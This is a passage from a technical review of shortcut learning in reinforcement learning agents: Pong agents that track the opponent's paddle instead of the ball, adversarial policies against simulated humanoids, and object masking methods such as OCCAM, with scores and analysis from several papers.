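To discourage copying, Game-TARS also gives repeated actions less weight in the loss. The first action in a run counts fully, and each repeat counts half as much as the one before. Five identical actions have a total weight of about 1.94 instead of 5, and no run reaches 2, however long. This gives changes of action much more influence on training. Deleting all idle frames would be simpler, but it would also remove examples where waiting is the right move.

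The previous action can be a useful input. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) gave it to a model trained on more than 8,300 hours of human play in 3D games. The model's behaviour became more human-like because it learned to hold a key for several frames before switching. Copying of the previous action was pronounced when the team had little data and the main network predicted the keys directly. It fell substantially with more data and a small separate network that turned the main network's output into key presses. The researchers conclude that larger models and datasets make policies rely more consistently on real causes, though at full scale they could measure this only approximately.

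More data can't help in every case. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot whose main model proposes an action while a second network learns to correct it. The second network's correct output is the human operator's action minus the proposal, which is also one of its inputs. The network can therefore get the proposal part of the answer exactly right by copying, however many recordings it sees. The paper adds that each known form of causal confusion has so far needed either its own fix or querying an expert throughout training, which takes a lot of resources. It also says that no one has shown any of the specific fixes to work on another form.

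## Pong: following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

The misleading cue in Pong is the opponent's paddle, which is part of the game, unlike the number that researchers drew on the screen in the imitation experiments. Delfosse and colleagues had built an agent whose decisions a person can read, which let them discover that agents were following the paddle.

### An agent with readable decisions

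They call their agent a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agent. It chooses a move in three stages, and each stage can use only what the one before it passes on:

screen images → objects → relations → action

The first stage lists the objects in the latest frames with their properties, such as type, current and previous position, size and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate values from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third uses these values to choose the action.

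During training, the third stage is a small neural network that learns from the game's reward through PPO. Afterwards, the VIPER algorithm fits a decision tree to the network's choices. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the relations, so a person can trace how any screen leads to a move. In a skiing game, for example, one SCoBot steered right because its skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

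SCoBots get objects' positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the console's memory with almost no errors, so they don't have to recognize objects in the picture. The researchers also tried a worse detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents that kept the neural network as their third stage still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

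In Pong, the tree's path for an example screen depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agent largely ignored the ball. One path is limited evidence, since other screens may take different paths and the tree only approximates the network that learned the game. But the path gave them a specific hypothesis to test.

### How closely the opponent tracks the ball

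The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. The researchers let a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 0.996.

A rough calculation shows that an agent could usually cover the ball by copying the height of the opponent's paddle. Heights in the game run from 34 to 190 pixels. If the ball spent equal time at every height, its standard deviation would be about 45 pixels. A correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the paddle and the ball leaves 1 − 0.996², or 0.8 per cent, of the variance unexplained, so an estimate of the ball's height from the opponent's paddle would typically be off by 45 × √0.008, or about 4 pixels. A paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it extends 8 pixels on either side of its centre, which is about twice the typical error.

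The correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle is probably weaker in games with a good player, who wins points by getting the ball away from the opponent. But this happens while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, when the agent doesn't need to return it. While the ball is travelling back towards the agent, the opponent has time to line up with it again.

### Freezing and hiding the opponent

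To break this link, researchers have to change how the opponent behaves, but the source code of Atari's games is not public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection of game variations, gets around this by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. It builds on earlier work that identified which memory cells hold each object's position, colour and visibility.

Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50, but only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. The game replaces the overwritten value in cell 50 at the next step without using it.

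Lazy-enemy Pong compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to tell which way it is moving. If the ball is heading for the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball, until the agent returns the shot. Blüml and colleagues later used a simpler rule, which reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, writes the opponent's previous height back into its memory cell.

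Hidden-enemy Pong changes only what appears on the screen. The opponent follows the ball and returns shots as usual, but its paddle is invisible.

### Scores before and after

In ordinary Pong, Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots averaged 17.2, and their pixel agents, which learned from the screen image with PPO, averaged 16.4. When the same agents played hidden-enemy Pong without further training, both kinds fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7, losing nearly every point. Pixel agents trained with DQN dropped similarly.

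Blüml and colleagues report results on lazy-enemy Pong for six kinds of pixel agent, all trained only on the ordinary game. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN. Each agent's score is the average of the middle half of its results, which reduces the influence of unusual games.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy-enemy Pong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
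| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. A score of −15 means losing a game about 21 points to 6. *HackAtari* reports a similar drop for a separate set of PPO agents, from 16.0 to −12.6.

Lazy-enemy Pong doesn't seem to be harder than ordinary Pong, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain these drops. PPO agents trained on it from the start averaged 18.1, slightly more than the 16.0 averaged by agents trained and tested on ordinary Pong. People also did slightly better on the lazy-enemy version, but the human evidence is weak. The participants had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes and lost badly at both versions, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their two scores overlap widely. After the drops, most of the trained agents scored only a little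 below these beginners.

IMPALA is the exception, since its drop from 9 to 6 is within the margin of error, though it was also a weaker player to begin with. The name refers to both a training method and the deeper network used with it, so either could be responsible. Blüml and colleagues state in their main text that the PPO agents used the simpler DQN network, but in their appendix that they used an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the network alone cannot explain why IMPALA's score held up.

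These three papers come from overlapping teams and use the same kind of memory edits. The 2025 follow-up adds more algorithms and more human players, but it is by the original group, so it is not an independent replication.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar picture

Hidden-enemy Pong hides the opponent's paddle on the left, which also creates a screen the network never saw in training. A pixel agent might fail because the screen is unfamiliar, as the Breakout agent did when green lines appeared, even if it had never used the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

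Lazy-enemy Pong is the better test because its screens show the usual objects in their usual colours. *HackAtari* classes it as a change to the game's dynamics, with "no distribution shift in term of pixel values". The opponent's paddle stays on screen, but its height no longer matches the ball's as the ball approaches the agent. Five of the six kinds of agent failed, so unfamiliar pixels can't fully explain the failures.

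The situation is still somewhat unfamiliar to the agents, which had rarely if ever seen a motionless opponent with the ball well above or below it. We can't tell from the scores whether an agent followed the frozen paddle or was merely confused by the odd combination, but we could tell from the agent's movements. An agent that followed the paddle would wait near its frozen height, so it would still return flat shots but miss steep ones. That could explain why most agents still won a few points, though relying partly on the ball would explain it equally well.

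A stricter test would be to draw the opponent's paddle 30 pixels above its true position throughout the game. An agent that relied entirely on that paddle would then place its own paddle about 30 pixels too high every time, while an agent that was merely confused by the altered image should not miss consistently in one direction.

### Why the saliency maps looked sensible

One of Delfosse and colleagues' pixel agents, a DQN agent, easily beat the opponent in ordinary Pong but could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible. The pixel agents' saliency maps, including this one's, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agents were tracking the ball and aiming past the opponent.

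The maps were misleading because a policy can use the same objects in different ways. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to a height that is a weighted average of the ball's height and the opponent's:

target = (1 − w) × ball + w × opponent

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle and the ball are at nearly the same height, so the agent goes to almost the same place whatever w is. If the opponent's paddle freezes at 60 while the ball arrives at 120, where the agent goes depends on w.

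| Weight on the opponent, w | Target | Distance from the ball | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 114 | 6 pixels | Returned |
| 0.2 | 108 | 12 pixels | Missed |
| 0.9 | 66 | 54 pixels | Missed |

All three policies respond to both objects, so a saliency map would highlight both for each policy. The highlights would differ in brightness, but a viewer wouldn't know how bright the opponent's paddle should be for an agent that uses it only to aim. The map also gives each region a separate value, so it can't show that the distance between the two paddles is what matters, whereas that distance appears explicitly in the SCoBot's tree.

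In the table, an agent that relies mostly on the ball, with a weight of only 0.2 on the opponent, misses as surely as one that nearly ignores the ball. A collapse in score on the lazy-enemy test is therefore evidence that the opponent's paddle influences the policy, but it doesn't measure how much. The claim that an agent largely ignores the ball is based on the SCoBot's tree, and nobody has a comparable tree for the pixel agents.

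### What other maps of Pong agents showed

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not reach. Watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But their blur maps showed that, as the ball approached, the agent attended to very little except its own paddle. After the kill shot, it attended almost entirely to the ball.

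They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. If the ball and the opponent always behave the same way, the agent can win the point with a well-timed series of moves and has little need to watch either. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to one particular opponent.

This supports the general idea that Pong agents overfit to their opponent but suggests a different shortcut. An agent that copies the opponent's height has to see the opponent, while one that replays a memorized sequence mainly needs to track its place in the sequence. Delfosse and colleagues also randomly repeated actions when training their pixel agents, which makes a memorized sequence less reliable.

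The blur maps may also have understated the importance of both the ball and the opponent's paddle, because the method blurs one region at a time. If the heights of the ball and the paddle carry nearly the same information, the agent can still use one when the other is blurred. The network's output may then change little in either case, even if the agent would fail with both blurred.

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) took more systematic measurements in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*. They trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. The first had normal rules, and the second added an extra ball that earned nothing. In the third, the extra ball bounced only off the agent's paddle, and the agent gained a point for returning it and lost one for missing it.

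The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which objects influenced individual neurons in the last layer before the output. They used 150 frames in which every object was visible and none overlapped. From these, they measured how much attention each object received on average and which objects a neuron responded to together.

Agents in the first two versions paid most attention to the ball that earned points, and those in the third slightly favoured the second ball. Some neurons responded to balls alone, and others to a ball combined with either the agent's paddle or the opponent's.

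That doesn't contradict the Pong shortcut, because a network can respond strongly to the ball and still misplace its paddle when the opponent freezes. The researchers also wrote their own Pong, and its opponent may not track the ball as Atari's does. In the two-ball test mentioned earlier, the agents' choices broadly matched the attention measurements. But in the version with a worthless second ball, an agent that copied the opponent might also have gone for the correct ball, since the opponent presumably follows that one. Freezing the opponent would help show whether the agent was following the ball or the opponent.

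The second ball in the third version serves as an unintended control. It never interacts with the opponent, so the position of the opponent's paddle is probably a poor guide to where that ball is. Agents that learned to return it must have located it some other way, most likely from the ball itself. This suggests that networks of this kind can track a ball when no easier cue is available.

### Why a network might prefer the paddle

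*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why an agent would use the paddle when it can see the ball. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

To study these separately, they generated examples belonging to one of two classes. Each example had a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, both of them numbers whose sign pointed to the class. The core feature's sign was right 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut's sign was right no more often than that. The network did not receive these numbers directly. It received a list of 100 inputs:

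x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The fixed random directions w_s and w_c spread each feature over all the inputs. α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in them. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, when the shortcut was 85 per cent accurate but 64 times as strong as the other feature, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Purely linear models showed almost none, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it.

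The researchers then encoded the two features in images as the colours of a circle and a square. The size of each shape set how available its feature was. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive.

Pong resembles this situation because the ball is the more accurate guide but the opponent's paddle is much larger. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may also be easier to follow from frame to frame. Applying Hermann and colleagues' findings to Pong is an inference, because they studied classifiers trained on labelled examples, not agents learning from reward.

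In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle agrees almost perfectly with the ball's, which may help explain why the agent follows the paddle. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the availability of a shortcut label in image classifiers rose as the label agreed more closely with the true one.

None of this fully explains the shortcut in the agent where Delfosse and colleagues first found it, a SCoBot. A SCoBot receives the positions of the ball and the paddle as numbers, so the ball's small size is no disadvantage. Screen flicker should not matter much either, because OCAtari reads the positions from the game's memory.

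The SCoBot may have used the paddle only because the two cues were almost interchangeable. In the earlier two-input example based on Song and colleagues' model, training from zero split the weight evenly between two equally good inputs. A decision tree tests one quantity at a time, so fitting a tree to a network with an even split might produce a tree that relies mainly on one of the two. If so, the tree would exaggerate how completely the original network ignored the ball. Partial reliance on the paddle could still explain the network's failure in hidden-enemy Pong, since the weighted-average example shows that it can be enough to cause a miss.

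### Taking the opponent out of the inputs

Because a SCoBot's inputs have names, a person can remove one without editing the picture. Delfosse and colleagues call this concept pruning. They deleted the opponent from the list of objects, so no later stage could use its position or its distance from other objects. They then trained new agents without it. In this report's terms, they masked the opponent in both training and testing.

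The pruned agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the unpruned SCoBots, so removing information about the opponent did not measurably hurt their play. They could also play hidden-enemy Pong, but this is expected because their inputs are the same whether or not the opponent is visible. The score in the ordinary game is more informative because it shows that the agents could play just as well by following the ball.

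The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the opponent, because the researchers also pruned colours, several relations and some redundant actions that they considered unnecessary for Pong. None of these is likely to have mattered as much as the opponent, but a cleaner experiment would have removed only the opponent.

The pruned agents could win without seeing the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues write that the agents did so with "vertical shots", which are hard for the opponent to catch. A steep shot changes height quickly, and the opponent follows the ball with a delay.

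The paper does not measure the angles of these shots, or compare them with the shots of agents that could see the opponent. Its appendix gives a reason to doubt that they were entirely new. A ball that hits the middle of the paddle comes back flat, and the opponent easily returns it. Only the outer 3 pixels at each end of the paddle produce a steep shot, so any agent that wins regularly probably uses them. The researchers estimate how often a beginner would hit a winning shot by chance as

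6/156 × 0.78 = 3 per cent

About one attempt in 33 produces a winner (6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03), where 6 is the number of suitable pixels, 156 is the range of heights, and 0.78 allows for steep shots that the opponent still catches. The pruned agents may have come to rely more on winning shots of this kind, or they may have played much like the others.

An agent may also gain little from seeing the opponent's paddle when it plays against this program. The paddle stays close to the ball's height, so the agent can infer roughly where it is from the ball, using the same correlation that makes the shortcut possible. Not seeing the paddle would be a greater disadvantage against a person, who might wait in the centre or guess where the next shot is going.

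Delfosse and colleagues also tried leaving the opponent visible and giving the agent a small extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. An untrained agent then hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230, which gave it more successes to learn from. The researchers observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. This remedy keeps the information the agent needs for aiming, but somebody has to know the right strategy well enough to reward it.

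Pruning can't be applied directly to an agent that learns from pixels, because its inputs have no names. One option is to filter the image instead. A later section covers agents that use object masks. Some of these agents still scored 12 in lazy-enemy Pong, even though the opponent stayed visible.

### When the paddle is good evidence

One objection is that the agents did nothing wrong. They were rewarded for beating one opponent, and that opponent's paddle does show where the ball is. Calling the paddle a spurious cue assumes the task was to play Pong in general, including against opponents that move differently. Delfosse and colleagues make that assumption when they describe the behaviour as goal misalignment.

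Some reliance on the paddle may even be the best policy for ordinary Pong. Suppose an agent can locate the ball from the screen with a typical error of 2 pixels, an invented figure, while the opponent's paddle gives an estimate with an error of 4. If the errors are independent, the most accurate estimate weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. The paddle then gets a weight of

(1/16) / (1/16 + 1/4) = 0.2

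and the ball gets 0.8. When the ball flickers out of view, the paddle deserves more weight still. Yet 0.2 was already enough to miss the ball in the earlier example. An agent could therefore combine its evidence sensibly in training and still lose to a lazy opponent.

An agent can therefore fail in lazy-enemy Pong without having confused the paddle with the ball. The SCoBot's tree suggests that at least one agent did confuse them. For the pixel agents, the result supports the narrower conclusion that they depended on an opponent that never stops following the ball. Training did not prepare them for any other kind. The PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent learned to beat it, but *HackAtari* does not report how they performed against the original one.

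## Hiding the opponent from a player in two-player physical games

In some games, a player needs to watch its opponent, but the opponent can exploit this. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that beat simulated humanoid robots by lying on the ground in odd positions. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from one of these robots, it beat the adversarial opponent almost every time but played much worse against a normal one.

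The robots receive numbers instead of screen images. Each player observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. The case shows what happens when a policy relies on an opponent's position and the opponent starts behaving differently, as in lazy-enemy Pong. Because the inputs aren't images, it can't show how a network picks objects out of a picture. As with the SCoBots, researchers can hide the opponent without editing a picture.

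### Opponents that win without playing well

The games and their trained players came from an earlier OpenAI project. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo each player tries to knock the other over. The players had trained for at least 680 million steps through self-play, which means playing against older versions of their opponents.

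Gleave and colleagues froze one trained player, the victim, and used PPO to train a new opponent, the adversary, against it for 20 million steps. The adversary was rewarded only for the result of each game. In You Shall Not Pass, the original blocker won 48 per cent of its games against the runner. The adversary won 86 per cent, although it never stood up or touched the runner. It writhed on the ground, and the runner fell over.

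The adversary had found particular positions that made the runner's network choose bad actions. A blocker on the ground is unfamiliar to the runner, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all were unfamiliar too, and they won less than 1 per cent of games.

The method worked less well in Sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other victims.

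### Replacing the opponent's position with a constant

To find out whether the adversary won through what the victim observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's joint positions with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The victim kept its trained weights and still observed its own body. This is masking in testing only. In slides for a talk, Gleave and colleagues give the runner's win rates in all four pairings:

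| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent's position visible | 52% | 14% |
| Opponent's position masked | 22% | 99% |

The second column of results is strong evidence that the adversary won by affecting what the runner observed. If it had won by physically blocking the runner, hiding its position would not have helped the runner.

The masked runner received the same opponent position whatever the blocker did, so it could respond to the blocker only through contact and the effects on its own body. That was enough against an adversary on the ground but not against a blocker that moved to intercept it, so the 99 per cent doesn't mean that the runner was good at dealing with opponents.

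As in hidden-enemy Pong, the drop from 52 to 22 per cent could come from lost information or from unfamiliar input. An independent re-implementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, helps separate the two. It found the same pattern in You Shall Not Pass. The masked runner won about 99 per cent of games against a newly trained adversary, but against the normal blocker, masking cut its win rate from about 50 per cent to between 19 and 25, depending on which of the page's two sets of figures is used. Against a motionless blocker, the runner won 98.8 per cent of games with or without the mask. Since the mask did not impair its running, most of the drop against the normal blocker probably came from lost information.

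The re-implementation got very different results in the other games. In Kick and Defend, masking cut one kicker's win rate against a motionless goalkeeper from 60.4 to 0.5 per cent. A motionless goalkeeper gives a kicker little to react to, so here the mask itself must have disrupted the policy.

The project page attributes the problem to how these games record positions. In You Shall Not Pass, a constant value keeps the imaginary opponent in one place, but in the other games the values give the opponent's position relative to the victim. Suppose the opponent starts 3 metres ahead and the victim walks 2 metres forward. A stationary opponent would now be 1 metre ahead, but a fixed input still puts it 3 metres ahead, as if it were backing away at the victim's speed. According to the page, Gleave and colleagues had avoided this by updating the relative position as the victim moved.

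The effect of masking may also depend on whether the player has memory. The runner's network has none, so it can't detect that the opponent's position never changes. The victims in Kick and Defend and Sumo do have memory, and a frozen opponent could disrupt their play over time. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games, but the clearest evidence that masking helps comes from a single runner in You Shall Not Pass.

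### A cycle instead of a ranking

These results form a cycle. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the unmasked runner, and the unmasked runner does better than the masked one against the normal blocker. No single ranking of the players can explain this, because masking helps the runner against the adversary but hurts it against the normal blocker.

The talk slides show the cycle with four players: the masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the unmasked runner, the unmasked runner beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. The unmasked runner beat the normal blocker in only 52 per cent of games, a lead small enough that chance alone could produce it with 1,000 games per pairing. The reversal in the table does not depend on that lead, since 52 per cent is far above 22.

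Gleave (2020) suggests in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that such cycles may explain why self-play left the victims vulnerable. Self-play is based on the assumption that a player that beats its recent opponents is getting better in general. In a game with cycles, the player may only be getting better against opponents like the recent ones.

Whether to mask the opponent therefore depends on who the opponent is likely to be. If a fraction p of games are against the adversary and the rest against the normal blocker, the runner's expected win rates are

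masked: 0.99p + 0.22(1 − p)

unmasked: 0.14p + 0.52(1 − p)

The two are equal when p = 0.30/1.15, or about 0.26. With these figures, masking is worthwhile only if more than about a quarter of the games are against this adversary.

Hiding the opponent would not improve an ideal decision-maker's expected result, because it could ignore any observation that didn't help. A trained network isn't guaranteed to do this, because its weights determine how it responds to every input, including opponent positions that never came up in training.

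Gleave and colleagues infer that observing more helps a player against ordinary opponents but gives an adversary more inputs to manipulate. To test whether the number of inputs matters, they compared two versions of Sumo, one between humanoids, where the opponent's position takes up 24 numbers, and one between four-legged "ants", where it takes up 15. The adversary won far less often in the ant version. This fits their hypothesis, but the bodies also differ in other ways. A four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple, so a bad action may do it less harm.

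The trade-off may also be less severe than it looks, because the runner had learned to play with the opponent visible and lost that information only in testing. The Pong agents that played well with the opponent hidden had been trained that way. A runner trained with the mask might learn a safer route or a sturdier gait and win more than 22 per cent of its games against the normal blocker, although it still couldn't dodge a blocker it couldn't locate.

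The blocker's position matters to play, as the position of the opponent's paddle does in Pong, and a runner ought to respond to it. But the runner's learned responses suit the opponents it faced in self-play and fail badly when the blocker is in some other positions. Hiding the blocker removes the good responses along with the bad ones.

### Unusual activity in the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of 128 artificial neurons in a victim's network while the victim played a normal opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these recordings, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The model gives a likelihood for any new pattern of activity, which can be used to measure how unusual the network's activity becomes against other opponents.

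The adversary produced the least likely activity. But random opponents produced activity only slightly more likely, and they almost never beat the runner. In Sumo between humanoids, even some normal opponents produced activity as unlikely as a random opponent's. Unusual activity therefore seems to accompany the attack but not to be enough to cause a loss. The masking test is better evidence of the cause, because it changed the suspected input and the runner started winning.

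The researchers also plotted the activity with t-SNE, a method for displaying many-dimensional data in two dimensions. For one kicker, the activity was more spread out against the adversary than against a random opponent. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE can distort distances.

### Retraining the victim instead

Gleave prefers to keep the opponent visible and retrain the victim against the adversary. He does not recommend blinding the victim, because a blinded victim loses too much skill against normal opponents.

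Training the runner against the adversary alone cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training it against both opponents worked better. The adversary then won about 11 per cent of games, and the normal blocker won 57 per cent, up from 48. That is a rise of 9 percentage points, compared with 30 for the mask. By the same calculation as before, retraining against both opponents is better than leaving the runner unchanged once about 11 per cent of games are against the original adversary.

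The retrained runner lost that advantage when the researchers trained a new adversary against it. The new adversary won 88 per cent of games, but it had to lie on the ground and trip the runner, whereas the first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner was harder to confuse. Masking would presumably not help against tripping, because a runner that can't locate a body on the ground can't step over it.

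Later work on retraining has had similar results. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) repeatedly trained a Go program against new adversaries. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries but still lost to newly trained ones. It was harder to attack when it could search more moves ahead. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied games with parties other than the two sides. After retraining against three adversarial agents, the victims scored 0.44 with those agents present and 0.82 without an attack.

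### Choosing a mask to suit the opponent

Since the best mask depends on the opponent, a team might keep several and choose between them. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) tests this idea on a map of connected points. Attackers try to reach flags, and defenders try to intercept the attackers. The defenders follow one fixed rule, such as moving towards the nearest attacker, while the attackers can choose from three rules. Before each game, a separate program decides which parts of the map each defender can see.

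The smallest test had one attacker, one defender and 12 points. With the whole map visible, the attacker could always capture the flag. The program found a mask that helped the defender stop an evasive attacker but not an attacker that took the shortest path. It then found another mask that worked against the shortest path but not against evasion. Randomly choosing between masks like these lowered the expected number of captures from 1 to 0.5, because the attacker couldn't tell which weakness the defender would have. The program eventually found masks that stopped both kinds of attacker.

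Some of the successful masks hid the attacker at a critical moment. The defender followed a rule to stay still when it saw no attacker, so these masks made it hold a good position instead of chasing the attacker.

The researchers then used street maps with two attackers and two defenders, and averaged the number of captures over ten starting arrangements:

| Defenders' rule and map | Everything visible | Random masks | Chosen masks |
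| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chase the nearest attacker, 100 points | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags, 100 points | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags, 200 points | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

Random masks gave no clear benefit, so the improvement came from choosing what to hide. The results varied widely between arrangements, and in some the program found no mask that helped.

This is also a more favourable setting for masking than the humanoid games. The program had access to all three attacking rules and could test masks against them in simulation. The defenders followed a written rule, so there was no trained network that an unfamiliar input could disrupt. Defenders also could not enter the parts of the map hidden from them, so some of the benefit may have come from keeping them in useful places.

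### Hiding other players during training

Another approach hides other players for part of training, so that a policy learns to act without observing them but can still use that information when it is available. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to teams of cooperating units in the strategy game StarCraft II. In each training game, the researchers randomly split a team into two groups and hid each group from the other by setting the relevant inputs to zero. They also sometimes replaced a group's actions with ones that disrupted cooperation.

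Teams trained this way coped better when a teammate was missing. With one randomly chosen marine disabled, teams of eight marines won 88.4 per cent of games, compared with 78.1 per cent when the researchers added random noise to the same inputs instead of hiding them. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers left out either the masking or the disruptive actions, so masking alone does not explain the whole result.

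The amount of masking also mattered. Robustness generally improved as the researchers allowed the smaller group to include more units, but a group that was too large could keep the team from learning a good policy. The tasks were cooperative, so the results don't show whether occasional masking would have protected the humanoid runner. To find out, researchers could hide the blocker in some of the runner's training games, then train a new adversary against that runner with the blocker visible.

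## Blanking everything except the game objects

Object masking keeps the game objects and hides everything else, whereas most of the masks described so far hide something a researcher had already picked out, such as the scoreboard or the opponent. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues located the objects in each Atari frame, set every pixel outside them to zero and trained an ordinary network on what was left. In a longer 2025 preprint, they named the method OCCAM, for Object-Centric Attention via Masking, and tested it on 12 games. The latest version of the work, a journal article titled *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on one form of the mask.

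The method can be used without knowing the shortcut in advance, but the detector must identify everything the player needs as an object, and in one of the 12 games it did not.

### Four forms of the mask

OCCAM needs a bounding box, or rectangle, around every object. In these experiments the boxes came from OCAtari, the tool that also gave the SCoBots object positions. Let I be the screen image and M an image of the same size that is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. M₁, M₂ and so on are defined like M, but each includes only the boxes for one type of object, such as the ball or the opponent's paddle.

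| Form | What the network receives | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object mask | I × M | The background |
| Binary mask | M | The background, and each object's colour, shape and type |
| Class mask | c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … | The background, and each object's colour and shape |
| Planes | M₁, M₂, … as separate images | The same as for the class mask |

The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, and each c is a fixed shade that stands for one type of object. (The formula for the class mask ignores overlapping boxes.)

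In Pong, an object mask leaves the ball and the two paddles in their original colours on a black screen. A binary mask turns them into three white rectangles, so the network has to tell the ball from a paddle by size and position. A class mask gives each rectangle a different shade. With planes, the network receives three separate images, each containing one rectangle.

Class masks and planes carry nearly the same information, but planes are easier for a network to use because each type of object has its own set of weights from the first layer on. Planes also make the input larger, so with a stack of four frames, Pong's three types of object would need 12 images instead of 4. Training an agent on planes took 6 to 10 hours, compared with 2 to 4 for plain pixels or the other masks.

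Two earlier papers combined planes with the raw frame, which OCCAM later dropped. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called the planes object channels and added them to the red, green and blue channels of the colour image. *Task-Relevant Object Discovery and Categorization for Playing First-person Shooter Games* (2018) did much the same in a shooter and got the best results when the network also received the raw frame, because the detector could miss something important or wrongly discard it.

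### Six kinds of input, one training method

The researchers trained agents with PPO on six kinds of input: plain pixels, the four masks, and a list of object coordinates that they call a semantic vector. The games were Amidar, Bank Heist, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Riverraid, Skiing and Space Invaders. For each game and input, they trained three agents with different random seeds, each for 40 million frames and only on the original game.

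Each agent then played ten games of the original and ten of each variation, with no further training. The masks stayed on in both training and testing. The scores below are averages over the 30 games, excluding roughly the best and worst quarters.

Training included the usual random repetition of actions. This was off in the main tests, so that only the variation could change the score, and on in a second set of tests.

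OCCAM's masks probably remove the score display as a side effect, as the crop in the 2013 version of DQN did, because the researchers do not seem to have counted the score as an object. They say the masks keep the objects relevant to the game, and they describe hidden-enemy Pong as a game in which the agent's paddle and the ball are the only observable objects, which would be wrong if the score digits counted. The plain-pixel agents could presumably still see the score, so some of the difference between them and the masked agents might come from the missing digits.

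### Pong against the lazy opponent

All six kinds of agent won ordinary Pong 21 to 0 in the tests without repeated actions. The table gives their scores in lazy-enemy Pong, where the opponent's paddle stops after returning the ball. The last column comes from the earlier four-page paper, which reports plain averages and includes no tests of class masks or planes.

| Input | No repeated actions | Repeated actions | Earlier paper |
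| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain pixels | −4.38 | −7.06 | −10.17 |
| Object masks | 20.00 | 12.06 | 8.60 |
| Binary masks | 11.25 | 11.56 | 7.17 |
| Class masks | 8.25 | 2.62 | – |
| Planes | 12.44 | 16.88 | – |
| Coordinate list | −21.00 | −19.25 | −17.63 |

In every column, each mask did better than plain pixels, and plain pixels did better than the coordinate list. The order among the masks is much less certain. Object masks lead in the first column, where they look almost perfect, but planes lead in the second.

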